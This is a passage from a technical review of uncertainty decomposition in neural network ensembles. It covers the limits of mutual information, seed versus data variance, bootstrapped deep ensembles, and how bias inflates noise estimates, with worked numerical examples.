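Mutual information depends on where the members' predicted probabilities lie, as well as on how far apart they are. Members that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020 nats, while members that predict 0.8 and 1.0 have 0.075, almost four times as much. The variance is 0.01 for both pairs.

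Wimmer and colleagues also claimed that spreading the members around the same average can lower the mutual information. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) prove this wrong in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, which shares four of its five authors with the original paper. If the average stays the same, so does its entropy. Spreading the members lowers their average entropy, because entropy is concave, so the mutual information must rise. The example in the original paper moves the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test this case. Later work, including *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), still repeats the claim.

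A more serious objection is that the average entropy, which is supposed to measure randomness in the label, depends on what the members have learned. Under complete ignorance it is 0.5 nats whatever the true label probabilities are. That is too high if the outcome is certain and too low if it is a fair coin toss, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Wimmer and colleagues therefore question whether the two parts should add up to the total. They argue that before any learning, both the total and the epistemic part should be at their maximum. If both have the same maximum, nothing remains for the aleatoric part, even when the label is random.

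Their experiments show this dependence. They trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and expressed the results on a scale from 0 to 1. The average entropy fell from 0.71 with 1% of the training data to 0.05 with all of it, although the photographs were just as ambiguous. The mutual information rose from 0.23 with 1% of the data to 0.33 with 2%, then fell to 0.07 with the full set. The rise may be partly due to chance, since each figure comes from only three runs.

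The split also depends on how the members are produced. Wimmer and colleagues shrank the handwritten digits in MNIST to 3 by 3 pixels. The mutual information was 0.01 for an ensemble but 0.31 for a Laplace approximation, which trains one network and draws the others from a normal distribution around its weights. The average entropies were closer, at 0.53 and 0.39. An ensemble user would have attributed nearly all the uncertainty to the low-resolution images, while a Laplace user would have attributed almost half of it to the model.

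### Choosing a different loss

Sale and colleagues' 2024 paper puts the entropy and variance versions into one framework based on proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster minimizes on average by reporting honest probabilities. For any such loss, the total uncertainty is the lowest average loss a forecaster can achieve without knowing which member is right. The aleatoric part is the average loss after learning this, and the epistemic part is the difference.

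For the earlier members at 0.9 and 0.1, the best prediction without knowing which is right is 0.5, which has an average log loss of 0.693. Knowing the right member lowers the log loss by 0.368, to 0.325. It lowers the squared error by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. Log loss therefore gives the entropy version, and squared error gives the variance version.

Other proposals keep log loss but compare the members differently. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra log loss from predicting with one probability vector when another is correct. Mutual information is the average divergence of the members from their average prediction. Reverse mutual information is the average divergence of that average prediction from the members, and the expected pairwise divergence compares the members with each other. The table gives the values for two equally weighted members, with pairs drawn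 at random so that half of them compare a member with itself.

| Probabilities of a sale | Variance | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information | Pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.879 |
| 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.075 | Infinite | Infinite |

The infinite values occur because one member assigns zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under the other. When the members' predictions are similar, the pairwise divergence is about twice the mutual information, so the two measures would rank inputs in nearly the same order.

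Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that such measures are not rivals, because most of them follow from a single calculation with different losses. Ordinarily, we draw outcomes from the true distribution and score the model's prediction. They do the reverse, drawing outcomes from a member and scoring the true probabilities as if they were the prediction. The average loss, which they call the expected subjective risk, then splits into three parts:

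expected subjective risk = bias + variance + generalised entropy

Under log loss, the variance term is the mutual information and the generalised entropy is the average entropy of the members. The bias term is the divergence of the average prediction from the truth. If the true probability of a sale is 0.8 and the members predict 0.9 and 0.1, the bias is 0.223, the mutual information is 0.368 and the average entropy is 0.325, which add up to 0.916. The usual total of 0.693 is the sum of the last two terms, so it leaves out the bias, as the corresponding formula for regression does. Jiménez and colleagues count this bias as epistemic uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues treat it as a separate check against reality, which requires knowing the truth.

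They reply to Wimmer and colleagues that the requirements are really demands on the loss. Log loss is very sensitive to differences near 0 and 1. Changing a probability from 0.8 to 1.0 removes a one-in-five chance of the other outcome, while changing it from 0.4 to 0.6 affects the loss much less. Squared error therefore suits anyone who wants the epistemic part to stay the same when all members' probabilities shift by the same amount. The reply explains why the measures differ, but it doesn't settle which loss suits a given decision or make the average entropy a better estimate of the true randomness.

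Alamri and colleagues also show that what disagreement between ensemble members means depends on how the ensemble will be used. If the user will pick one member at random, its disagreement with the others is uncertainty about the choice of model. If the user will always predict with the average, there is no model to choose, and the same 0.368 becomes part of the entropy of the averaged prediction.

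In practice, the choice between entropy and variance often matters little. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on pictures of clothing and tested whether the epistemic part was higher for images of handwritten digits. The AUROC was 0.895 for mutual information and 0.882 for variance. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, the scores were 0.760 and 0.761.

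### What a small ensemble cannot represent

All these measures are computed from a limited number of members, which restricts the values they can take. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) works out which pairs of average entropy and mutual information are possible with N members. Suppose there are two classes and each of five members is certain of its answer, so the average entropy is zero. The members can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the mutual information can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. A very large ensemble could also reach values in between, such as 0.3 nats when about 9% of its members are certain of the less popular class.

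To produce values in between, at least one member has to be less than certain, which raises the average entropy. The cheapest way is to keep the other members certain and let one divide its probability between two classes. If that member gives the second class a probability of s, and H(s) is the entropy of the vector (s, 1 − s), the average entropy is

H(s) / N

Since H(s) is at most ln 2, the average entropy on this boundary never exceeds ln 2 / N. This limit is 0.139 nats with five members and 0.069 with ten. When the average entropy is above this limit, a small ensemble can produce every pair of values that an ensemble of unlimited size can.

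Christensen and colleagues prove that these configurations form the boundary when there are two classes. If two members give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, changing them to 0.7 and 1.0 keeps the average the same but reduces their combined entropy from 0.825 to 0.611. Such a change is possible whenever two members are uncertain, so an ensemble with the lowest average entropy for a given total has at most one uncertain member. For three or more classes, the claim about the boundary is a conjecture supported by simulations. The limit of ln 2 / N is proved for these configurations with any number of classes, but with three or more it applies to the whole set of impossible pairs only if the conjecture is true.

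The boundary matters most for confident predictions. Suppose four of five ensemble members are certain that a house will sell, while the fifth gives a probability of s that it won't. The table shows the results for this case, which gives the highest possible mutual information for each level of total uncertainty.

| s | Average entropy | Mutual information | Mutual information as a share of the total |
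|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.186 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.033 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 22% |

As the total approaches zero, the largest share of it that can be mutual information also approaches zero. The decomposition therefore assigns most of the remaining uncertainty in a very confident five-member ensemble to the data, whatever its real cause. Adding members raises this limit. For the total of 0.098 in the middle row, going from five members to ten raises the maximum share from 34% to 49%. The limit also links the two estimates at low values, which may contribute to the correlations between them examined in a later section.

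Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information on average. Suppose half of all the networks that training could produce would give a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so the true mutual information is 0.368. Two networks drawn at random agree half the time, giving zero, so the average estimate is 0.184. With five networks it is 0.299, which is 19% too low. The average entropy is unbiased, so the shortfall comes from the total entropy, because the average prediction of a few networks is usually closer to their individual predictions than the average over all possible networks would be.

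Christensen and colleagues reduce this error with a jackknife correction, which needs no extra training. It replaces the entropy of the average prediction with

N × H(average of all members) − (N − 1) × average of H(average without member i)

If two members give 0.9 and 0.1, this equals 2 × 0.693 − 0.325 = 1.061, and subtracting the average entropy leaves a mutual information of 0.736. If the two members agree, the result is zero. The average of these two results is 0.368, which is correct. But 0.736 is more than the maximum of 0.693 for two classes, so the correction is better suited to averages over many inputs than to a single prediction.

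In tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the average corrected mutual information stayed mostly flat as the ensemble grew. It still rose while there were fewer members than classes, because mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of either number. Larger ensembles were also better at detecting images from three classes left out of training.

### Shrinking disagreement in large networks

Measured disagreement also tends to shrink as the individual networks grow. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found this in Bayesian networks, which represent uncertainty with a distribution over their weights. According to Christensen and colleagues, the epistemic part became small in large models even with little training data, when it should be large. Fellaji and Pennerath warn that this makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

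Christensen and colleagues saw a similar decline in image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters. They used ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which produces different predictions from one network by randomly switching off units. Both parts of the uncertainty shrank as the networks grew, and mutual information fell to about 20% of the total in the largest. However, the larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting the missing classes, so the smaller uncertainty values did not make the ranking less useful. The average entropy often detected those classes better than mutual information did, even though unfamiliar images are supposed to raise the epistemic part, which mutual information measures.

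They attribute some of the decline to the boundary. Larger networks make more confident predictions, and confident predictions from a small ensemble cannot have a high share of mutual information. Another possible cause, which they credit to a 2025 paper by Kirsch, is that a large network may act like an ensemble of smaller ones. Averaging inside each network would then remove much of the disagreement between networks. Kirsch's experiments with wider networks and with ensembles of ensembles fit this idea. Adding members to the ensemble should help if the boundary is the cause, but it would not undo averaging within each network.

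Such averaging would reduce the seed variance but not the data variance. If each large network behaves like an average of ten independent small ones, changing the seed will produce only a tenth as much variance between large networks as between small ones. A deep ensemble trains all its members on the same data set, so it leaves out the data variance. Its members could make nearly identical predictions that are all wrong because of the examples that happened to be in that data set. Including the data variance requires resampling the data, as a bootstrap estimate of mutual information does.

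## Telling sampling variation from training randomness

A bootstrap that gives each replicate a new seed measures the total model variance but doesn't separate the part due to the data from the part due to the seed. Separating them requires training several networks on each of several data sets and changing only the seed within a data set. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021) points out that this nested sampling multiplies the computation required. For example, 20 replicates with 5 seeds each require training 100 networks.

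### Splitting the variance

Networks trained on the same data set differ only because of their seeds, so the average variance within data sets estimates the seed variance. To estimate the data variance, we average the predictions for each data set and measure how much these set means vary. A mean over S seeds still contains 1/S of the seed variance, so we subtract it:

data variance = variance of the set means − seed variance / S

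Suppose that with 5 seeds per data set, the average variance within a data set is 1.5 and the variance of the data set means is 1.2. The seed variance is then 1.5, and the data variance is 1.2 − 1.5/5 = 0.9. A single network, trained on new data with a new seed, has a variance of 0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4. The average of five networks trained on the same data has a variance of 0.9 + 1.5/5 = 1.2.

The members of a deep ensemble share one data set, so their spread estimates only the seed variance, 1.5. That is less than the total variance of a single network (0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4) but more than that of the five-network average (0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2). If the data variance were 3 instead of 0.9, the totals would be 4.5 and 3.3, but the spread would still be 1.5.

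The split follows from the law of total variance, with training runs grouped by data set, so it holds even if training is more sensitive to the seed on some data sets than on others. Huang and colleagues originally assumed that the two sources were uncorrelated, but called this assumption too restrictive in a note added in 2023. The calculation requires fresh seeds for each data set. If every data set used the same five seeds, any shift those seeds caused would affect all the set means equally and would not show up in their variance, so subtracting a fifth of the seed variance would remove too much.

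Adding data sets usually helps more than adding seeds. If predictions are normally distributed, estimating the data variance of 0.9 from 20 data sets with 5 seeds each would give a standard error of 0.39, almost all of it due to having only 20 data sets. The standard error would fall to 0.36 with 33 data sets and 3 seeds each, and rise to 0.50 with 10 data sets and 10 seeds each.

Another option is to train 50 networks on separate replicates with separate seeds, train 50 more on the original data with separate seeds, and subtract the variance of the second group's predictions from that of the first. This gives 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9 again, but with a standard error of 0.57. This method also measures the seed variance for only one data set.

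Ben Arie and Gorfine (2024), in *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning*, warn against measuring how far the bootstrap predictions fall from the original network's prediction instead of from their own average. Each difference would then contain the seed noise of two networks. In the example, the estimated variance would be 0.9 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.9 instead of 2.4, and the intervals would be 27% too wide. Ben Arie and Gorfine therefore train about 100 networks on the original data and measure how far the bootstrap predictions fall from those networks' average prediction, which has almost no seed noise.

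The correction was tested on simulated survival data, where a network predicts a person's chance of still being alive at each future time. The uncorrected method's confidence bands contained the true survival curve too often in all five settings. The corrected bands came reasonably close to the intended coverage, although one setting needed a deeper network. The correction takes a lot of computation, with 100 networks for the average and 200 for the bootstrap in each simulated data set.

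### Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles

Sluijterman and colleagues estimate both parts for about 30% more training than an ordinary deep ensemble. Their method, called Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles, is a parametric bootstrap that repeats only the end of training:

1. Train five mean-variance networks on all the data with different seeds, and save a copy of each after 70% of its training.
2. For each network, simulate a new target at every training input, using the mean and noise variance that the network predicts there.
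3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of training with the new targets.

The variance among the five original networks estimates the seed variance. The average squared difference between each original network and its retrained version estimates the data variance. Starting from a late copy makes it likely that the retrained network will end up close to the original one, so that the difference reflects the new targets and not a new seed. The final prediction is still the average of the five original networks, so the method costs nothing in accuracy. Its confidence interval is

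ȳ(x) ± t × √(data variance + seed variance / 5)

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. For 95% confidence t is 2.78, so the variances of 0.9 and 1.5 give ȳ(x) ± 3.0.

Retraining on simulated targets differs most clearly from an ordinary deep ensemble when networks overfit. Sluijterman and colleagues trained large networks on seven points of pure noise. The deep ensemble's members all memorised the same seven targets, so their predictions at those points were almost identical. The retrained networks memorised different targets, and their predictions moved far from those of the original networks, correctly showing that the predictions depended on the noise. The method would fail if the predicted noise variance had collapsed to zero, because the simulated targets would then equal the predictions.

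Sluijterman and colleagues checked the two estimates on targets simulated from a known distribution. They fitted one random forest to a real data set and treated its predictions as the true means, then fitted another to the squared residuals and treated its predictions as the true noise variances. They could then generate any number of new sets of targets. The table compares their estimates, made using 50 networks, to the variance across 50 networks that were each trained on a new set of targets.

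| Simulation based on | Seed variance | Data variance from retraining | Sum | Variance with new targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 1.52 | 0.91 | 2.43 | 2.44 |
| Concrete strength | 6.45 | 6.02 | 12.47 | 13.03 |
| Building energy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.0017 | 0.0016 | 0.0033 | 0.0027 |

The sums are within 5% of the correct total in the first three rows but 22% too high for Kin8nm. The agreement also depends on how much of the training is repeated. Repeating none of it would give a data variance of zero, and repeating all of it would bring in the seed variance. On the Boston simulation, the average width of an 80% confidence interval rose from 2.84 when 10% of the training was repeated to 3.70 when 40% was, with no sign of levelling off. Coverage also improved, but this is weak evidence for repeating more of the training, because bias was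 making the intervals miss too often and any widening would have helped.

The coverage test used eight such simulations with 100 data sets each. For every test input, Sluijterman and colleagues counted how many of the 100 confidence intervals contained the true mean. On the concrete simulation, the coverage of 80% intervals typically differed from 80% by 16 percentage points with their method and by 29 points with a deep ensemble. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 4 points. Their method came closer to 80% on seven of the eight simulations. The exception was Kin8nm, where it was off by 9 points and the ensemble by 8. But it was still off by 33 points on the yacht simulation, compared with 37 for the ensemble.

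The exception has a plausible explanation. The deep ensemble's intervals used the members' full spread, which averages 0.8 times the seed variance when the formula divides by five. The correct variance for the average prediction is the data variance plus 0.2 times the seed variance, which comes to the same amount when the data variance is 0.6 times the seed variance. On Kin8nm, subtracting the seed variance from the total leaves a data variance of 0.0010, or 0.59 times the seed variance. The deep ensemble's intervals therefore had about the right width by coincidence, while retraining overestimated the data variance.

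An ordinary bootstrap ensemble did much worse. On Kin8nm, its 80% intervals were nearly as wide as the deep ensemble's but almost never contained the true mean, so they must have been centred in the wrong place. This fits the loss of accuracy that others found with bagging.

Because the inputs stay fixed, their method leaves out the variation that new inputs would cause.

A separate experiment on protein structure compared 50 networks trained on the same simulated targets with 50 trained on different ones, for training sets of increasing size. Below about 5,000 examples, the data variance was larger than the seed variance. The data variance also fell more slowly than classical theory predicts, roughly in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so four times as much data would only halve it.

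### Removing the seed variance with a second network

It is also possible to remove the seed variance from a prediction before estimating the data variance. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, do this with one additional network. They rely on neural tangent kernel theory, according to which the weights of an extremely wide network hardly move during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model. If s(x) is the output of the untrained network, the trained network predicts

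ŷ(x) = s(x) + Σ wᵢ(x) [yᵢ − s(xᵢ)]

The weights wᵢ(x) depend on the training inputs but not on the targets or the seed. The seed therefore affects the prediction only through s, part of which remains after training.

The second network starts from the same random weights, but all its training targets are zero. By the same formula, it predicts s(x) − Σ wᵢ(x) s(xᵢ), which is the part of the first prediction that depends on the seed. Subtracting it leaves Σ wᵢ(x) yᵢ, the average prediction over all seeds. Suppose one seed gives a prediction of 11.2 and its zero-target network gives 0.7, while another seed gives 9.9 and −0.6. Both corrected predictions are 10.5. The targets are zero because untrained networks of this kind output zero on average. For other kinds, the targets are the average untrained output at each input.

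After the correction for the training seed, the remaining variation comes only from the data. Huang and colleagues estimate it either by dividing the data into batches and computing a corrected prediction from each, or by using the Cheap Bootstrap, which measures how far the replicates' predictions fall from the original one. Ben Arie and Gorfine describe how the Cheap Bootstrap would count the seed variance twice without the correction. An interval requires at least two corrected predictions, and therefore four networks, but with so few it is very wide.

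They tested the method on a sum of sine curves with 2 to 16 inputs and 128 to 1,024 training examples. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean in 95 to 100% of repetitions, compared with 86 to 99% for Monte Carlo dropout. With 16 inputs and 1,024 examples, the squared error on new data was 0.00316 for one network, 0.00191 for the average of two, 0.00120 for the average of five and 0.00074 for the corrected prediction. These errors fit the theory well. If the correction removes all the seed variance, that variance is 0.00316 − 0.00074 = 0.00242, and the expected error is about 0.00195 for the average of two networks and 0.00122 for the average of five.

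However, the conditions were close to ideal. The targets had almost no noise, the coverage test used a single input, and the networks had up to 32,768 units in each hidden layer. The theory also assumes that every training step uses all the data, so that the starting weights are the only source of randomness. Ordinary networks learn from small batches in random order, and their weights can move far from their starting values, so the second network would probably remove only part of the seed variance.

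### Splitting mutual information

For classification, Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use a bootstrap to split the mutual information instead of the variance. They first ask what the bootstrap estimate means. In Bayesian statistics, the data turn a prior distribution over the network's parameters into a posterior, and the mutual information measures how much networks drawn from that posterior disagree. With two classes and many examples, Jain and Bates show that it is approximately

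variance of the predicted probability / [2p(1 − p)]

where p is the true probability of one class. This explains why members at 0.8 and 1.0 have more mutual information than members at 0.4 and 0.6, although the variance is 0.01 in both cases. For the second pair, p is about 0.5 and the formula gives 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which matches the exact value. For the first pair it gives 0.056, compared with an exact value of 0.075, because the approximation is less accurate near 1.

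They then prove that the ratio of the bootstrap estimate to the Bayesian mutual information approaches 1 as the data set grows. The main assumptions are that some setting of the parameters gives exactly the true class probabilities, that no other setting does, and that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. Neural networks break the second assumption, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first two are doubtful for deep networks.

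To apply the estimate to real networks, several networks are trained on each replicate with different random seeds. The average prediction of the networks trained on one replicate is called a set mean. The data part is the entropy of the overall average prediction minus the average entropy of the set means. The seed part is the average entropy of the set means minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. Suppose two networks give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 on one replicate, and two give 0.5 and 0.3 on another. The set means are 0.8 and 0.4, and the overall average is 0.6. The data part is 0.673 − 0.587 = 0.086 nats, and the seed part is 0.587 − 0.560 = 0.027 nats.

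Jain and Bates used Dirichlet weights to make the replicates. They trained networks with 10 seeds on each of 10 replicates, but for ImageNet they used only 4 seeds on each of 4 replicates. The table shows the average size of the data part and the average mutual information of an ordinary deep ensemble, both relative to the seed part.

| Data set | Training examples | Network | Data part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part |
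|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 50,000 | Trained from scratch | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1.28 million | Trained from scratch | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, 2 classes) | 900 | Small new network using features from a pretrained one | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| AG News (articles, 4 classes) | 120,000 | Pretrained language model with further training | 0.42 | 0.88 |

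Variation from the training seed was larger than variation from sampling on every data set, and deep ensembles captured most of the seed variation. Their uncertainty estimates also ranked test inputs in nearly the same order as the seed variation did, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96.

The true data-to-seed ratios are probably lower than these, because the set means still contain seed noise and Jain and Bates describe no correction for it. When disagreements are small, mutual information behaves like a variance, so this noise adds about 1/10 to the ratio with 10 seeds and 1/4 with 4. Subtracting it would lower the ratios to roughly 0.11 for CIFAR-10, 0.25 for ImageNet, 0.45 for ISIC and 0.32 for AG News. However, the ISIC and AG News experiments leave out some data variance, because the pretrained networks stayed the same and only the examples for the new task varied.

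Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture most of an estimate that is provably close to the Bayesian answer. The experiments support the first half of this claim better than the second. The theorem is about the exact best fit to each replicate. Under its assumptions, every seed would lead to the same fit, so both the seed part and the spread of a deep ensemble would be zero. The proof therefore justifies the data part, which deep ensembles leave out, but does not show whether seed variance resembles Bayesian uncertainty.

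Jain and Bates also tried to estimate the data part of the uncertainty without retraining, using influence functions. An influence function estimates how a network's parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more. They trained one small network on handwritten digits, multiplied each example's influence by its change in bootstrap weight, and added the results to the parameters of the last two layers. This produced 100 approximate bootstrap networks with little computation. The mutual information computed from these networks was correlated with the estimate from Monte Carlo dropout but was about ten times smaller.

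Jain and Bates suggest that the approximation is too small because it starts from a single trained network and so leaves out the seed part. This may not be the whole explanation, since leaving out the seed part would reduce the total by a factor of only about three to six if the ratios in the table applied here. Adjusting only the last two layers may account for some of the rest, and dropout is not a reliable standard of comparison. The result is discouraging for the orthogonal bootstrap, which depends on such approximations.

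### Repeated draws from a known source

All these bootstrap estimates use resampled data in place of new data. Jiménez and colleagues instead used an artificial source with one input, from which they could draw as many new data sets as they wanted. The true curve oscillates rapidly at low inputs, where there is almost no noise, and becomes smooth at high inputs, where there is a lot of noise. They drew 20 data sets of each size and trained 10 networks on each set. They used the variance of the 200 predictions for each size as the reference for the model variance. The table gives averages over the test inputs.

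| Training examples | Repeated draws | Deep ensemble | Bootstrap ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Both ensembles estimated less than a third of the reference variance. When Jiménez and colleagues removed the data variance from the reference, the deep ensemble's estimates came much closer to it, which supports their conclusion that deep ensembles capture only seed variance.

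But the missing data variance does not seem large enough to explain the whole gap. Jiménez and colleagues found that the seed variance was larger than the data variance at almost every input. A deep ensemble that captured all the seed variance should therefore have estimated more than half the total, not 17% or 31%. Differences in training may have contributed, since the reference networks all trained for 500 passes through the data, while the ensembles trained for 50, 250 or 500. The ensemble averages also varied widely between the five runs.

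The bootstrap ensemble should have had the larger spread, since its members differed in both data and seed. Each member trained on a sample 60% as large as the original data. If the samples had no duplicates, the size correction for subsamples would multiply the part of the spread that comes from the data by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Even applying this factor to the whole spread would only raise it from 0.006 to 0.009. The experiment shows that a bootstrap ensemble can greatly underestimate the true model variance, but it didn't include full-sized replicates.

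A second experiment used records of New York taxi trips. There was no known distribution to sample from, but there were enough records to use separate subsets in place of new samples. Jiménez and colleagues divided 1.2 million records into 100 subsets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seed and 0.0033 from the data. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the records gave an estimate of 0.0083, and a bootstrap ensemble gave 0.0082. The deep ensemble's estimate was about 86% of the seed variance and 64% of the total, much closer than in the artificial example.

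The data variance of 0.0033 may also include seed noise. Averaging over five seeds per subset would leave a fifth of the seed variance, or 0.0019, in the variance of the subset means. Jiménez and colleagues do not mention subtracting it. If they didn't, more than half of the data variance came from the seeds.

### Which part is larger

The protein experiment found more data variance than seed variance in small training sets, while most of the other results point the other way.

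| Experiment | Training examples | What varied between data sets | Data ÷ seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sluijterman and colleagues, proteins | Below about 5,000 | Targets only | Above 1 |
| Sluijterman and colleagues, four simulations | Differs by simulation | Targets only | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Jain and Bates | 900 to 1.28 million | Weights of the examples | 0.21 to 0.55 |
| Jiménez and colleagues, artificial | 50 to 500 | Everything | Below 1 at almost all inputs |
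| Jiménez and colleagues, taxis | About 12,000 | Everything | 0.34 |

The amount of data alone cannot explain the disagreement. The artificial data sets were much smaller than 5,000 examples, yet their seed variance was larger. In Jain and Bates's experiments, the ratio was nearly the same for 900 skin images as for 1.28 million photographs. More data reduces both parts, so their ratio need not change much.

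The task probably matters more. In the formula for very wide networks, noise in the targets contributes Σ wᵢ(x)² times the noise variance, assuming that variance is the same everywhere. The seed's contribution doesn't depend on the targets, so doubling the noise variance would double the data variance and leave the seed variance unchanged. This fits the nearly noiseless sine experiment, where seed variance made up about three quarters of a single network's error. Networks that are hard to train consistently should also have more seed variance. The rapidly oscillating curve may be such a case, though no experiment has varied noise and difficulty separately.

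At a given input, variance and mutual information give about the same ratio between the two parts, because each part of the mutual information is roughly the corresponding variance divided by 2p(1 − p). Averages over many inputs can differ, because mutual information gives more weight to confident predictions.

How the data are varied has a clearer effect. Changing only the targets leaves out variation in the inputs, so the protein result would probably be even stronger with completely new samples. Separate subsets give the data variance for the size of a subset, not for the full data set. For all 1.2 million taxi records, that variance would be about 100 times smaller if it fell in proportion to 1/n, but only 10 times smaller at the slower rate in the protein experiment. Leftover seed noise also inflates the data part when there are few seeds and no correction.

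Even a reliable ratio for single networks can mislead people who use ensembles, because averaging reduces only the seed variance. If the data variance is half the seed variance, it makes up a third of the model variance for a single network, 71% for a five-network average and 83% for a ten-network average.

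## How bias enters the noise estimate, and what repeated labels reveal

Training several networks on each of several data sets measures both parts of the model variance, but not the bias. Bias enlarges the residuals, so a method that estimates noise from residuals includes the bias in its noise estimate.

### How the leak arises

Suppose that the average prediction at an input, over all possible retrainings, is off by b. The expected squared residual on held-out data is then the noise variance plus b² plus the model variance. Subtracting the model variance, as Heskes does, leaves

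noise variance + b²

If the average squared residual is 6.0 and the model variance is 1.2, the estimated noise variance is the difference, 4.8. But if the squared bias b² is 0.8, the true noise variance is 4.0. The model appears to cause 20% of the expected squared error when it causes a third (1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 out of 6.0). The total is right either way, so the width of a prediction interval does not reveal the mistake.

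A mean-variance network has the same problem. For a fixed prediction ŷ(x), the Gaussian likelihood is highest on average when the predicted variance equals the expected squared residual, which is

noise variance + [f(x) − ŷ(x)]²

The bracketed term is the network's whole error at x, so the learned variance includes the random error of that particular network as well as the bias. The variance can still be too low if the network memorises its training targets.

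Jiménez and colleagues have this formula in their appendix, but their main text counts the noise twice by adding the noise variance to the expected value of [y − ŷ(x)]², which already includes it. With a noise variance of 4.0 and a squared model error of 2.0, the main-text version gives 10.0 instead of 6.0. This error does not affect their argument that the learned variance exceeds the noise variance wherever the predicted mean is wrong. They add that neither fitting the mean first nor reweighting the loss changes this. Both remedies can improve the mean, but the best-fitting variance still includes any remaining error.

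### Why networks agree on a wrong answer

The members of an ensemble usually share an architecture, a form of regularisation and a stopping rule. If these choices make one network smooth over a sharp peak, they make the others smooth over it too, and resampling the data doesn't help. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *DEUP* that the variance of a deep ensemble misses errors of this kind. Such errors can occur even when a network is large and flexible enough to represent the true relation, because regularisation, early stopping and a limited computing budget restrict which functions training can reach.

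Regularisation can move uncertainty from the model estimate to the noise estimate. Suppose a certain type of house sells for 1 more than the overall average, and the data include four such houses, with a noise variance of 4. The average of their four prices is an unbiased prediction with a variance of 1. Regularisation that pulls this prediction halfway towards the overall average cuts its variance to 0.25 but adds a squared bias of 0.25. The expected squared error still falls, from 5 to 4.5. However, the variance of retrained predictions now captures only half of the model's remaining squared error of 0.5, and the squared bias raises the noise variance estimated from held-out residuals to 4.25.

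### A noiseless region that looked noisy

Jiménez and colleagues show an extreme case with the artificial curve from their repeated-draws experiment. The true mean is sin(1/[5(x + 0.16)³]) and the noise variance is x⁴. Between inputs of 0 and 0.1, the curve completes about six full waves, while the noise variance stays below 0.0001. A training set of 500 examples has only about 15 in this range.

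The regularised networks of a deep ensemble did not learn the waves. They made similar errors at low inputs, so the spread of their predictions was small and their noise estimates included the error. A flat line through the middle of a wave of this height has an average squared error of 0.5, which would make a mean-variance network's estimate of the noise variance thousands of times too large. Increasing the number of examples from 50 to 500 reduced the spread further, but the noise estimate at low inputs stayed too high. The other methods that gave low estimates of model uncertainty there also overestimated the noise.

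The deep ensemble's predictions deviated from the true mean by an average of 0.147 with 100 training examples and 0.100 with 500. Jiménez and colleagues compare these deviations directly with the ensemble's variances of 0.007 and 0.004, but the variances are in squared units and the deviations are not. Squaring the deviations gives at least 0.022 and 0.010, which is still two and a half to three times the variances. With only five runs, the deviations probably include some random error as well as bias.

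Much less bias entered the noise estimate on the New York taxi records. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the records estimated an average noise variance of 0.1222, compared with a reference value of 0.1218. The gap was wider where the predictions were most biased. The reference came from similar networks trained on all the records, so both numbers would include any bias that persists with more data.

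### What single labels leave open

Most data sets have only one target for each distinct input, so a rapidly oscillating curve without noise and a smooth curve with noise can fit the data equally well. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, explain that the usual solution is to assume some regularity, so that we can also learn about an input from the outcomes at nearby inputs. The oscillating curve violates that assumption.

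Comparing two similar houses shows how much the noise estimate depends on the assumption that similar houses have similar true mean prices. On average, half the squared difference between their prices equals the noise variance plus half the squared difference between their true means. If the true means differ by 0.1, the estimate is too high by only 0.005, but if they differ by 2, it is too high by 2. The two prices alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

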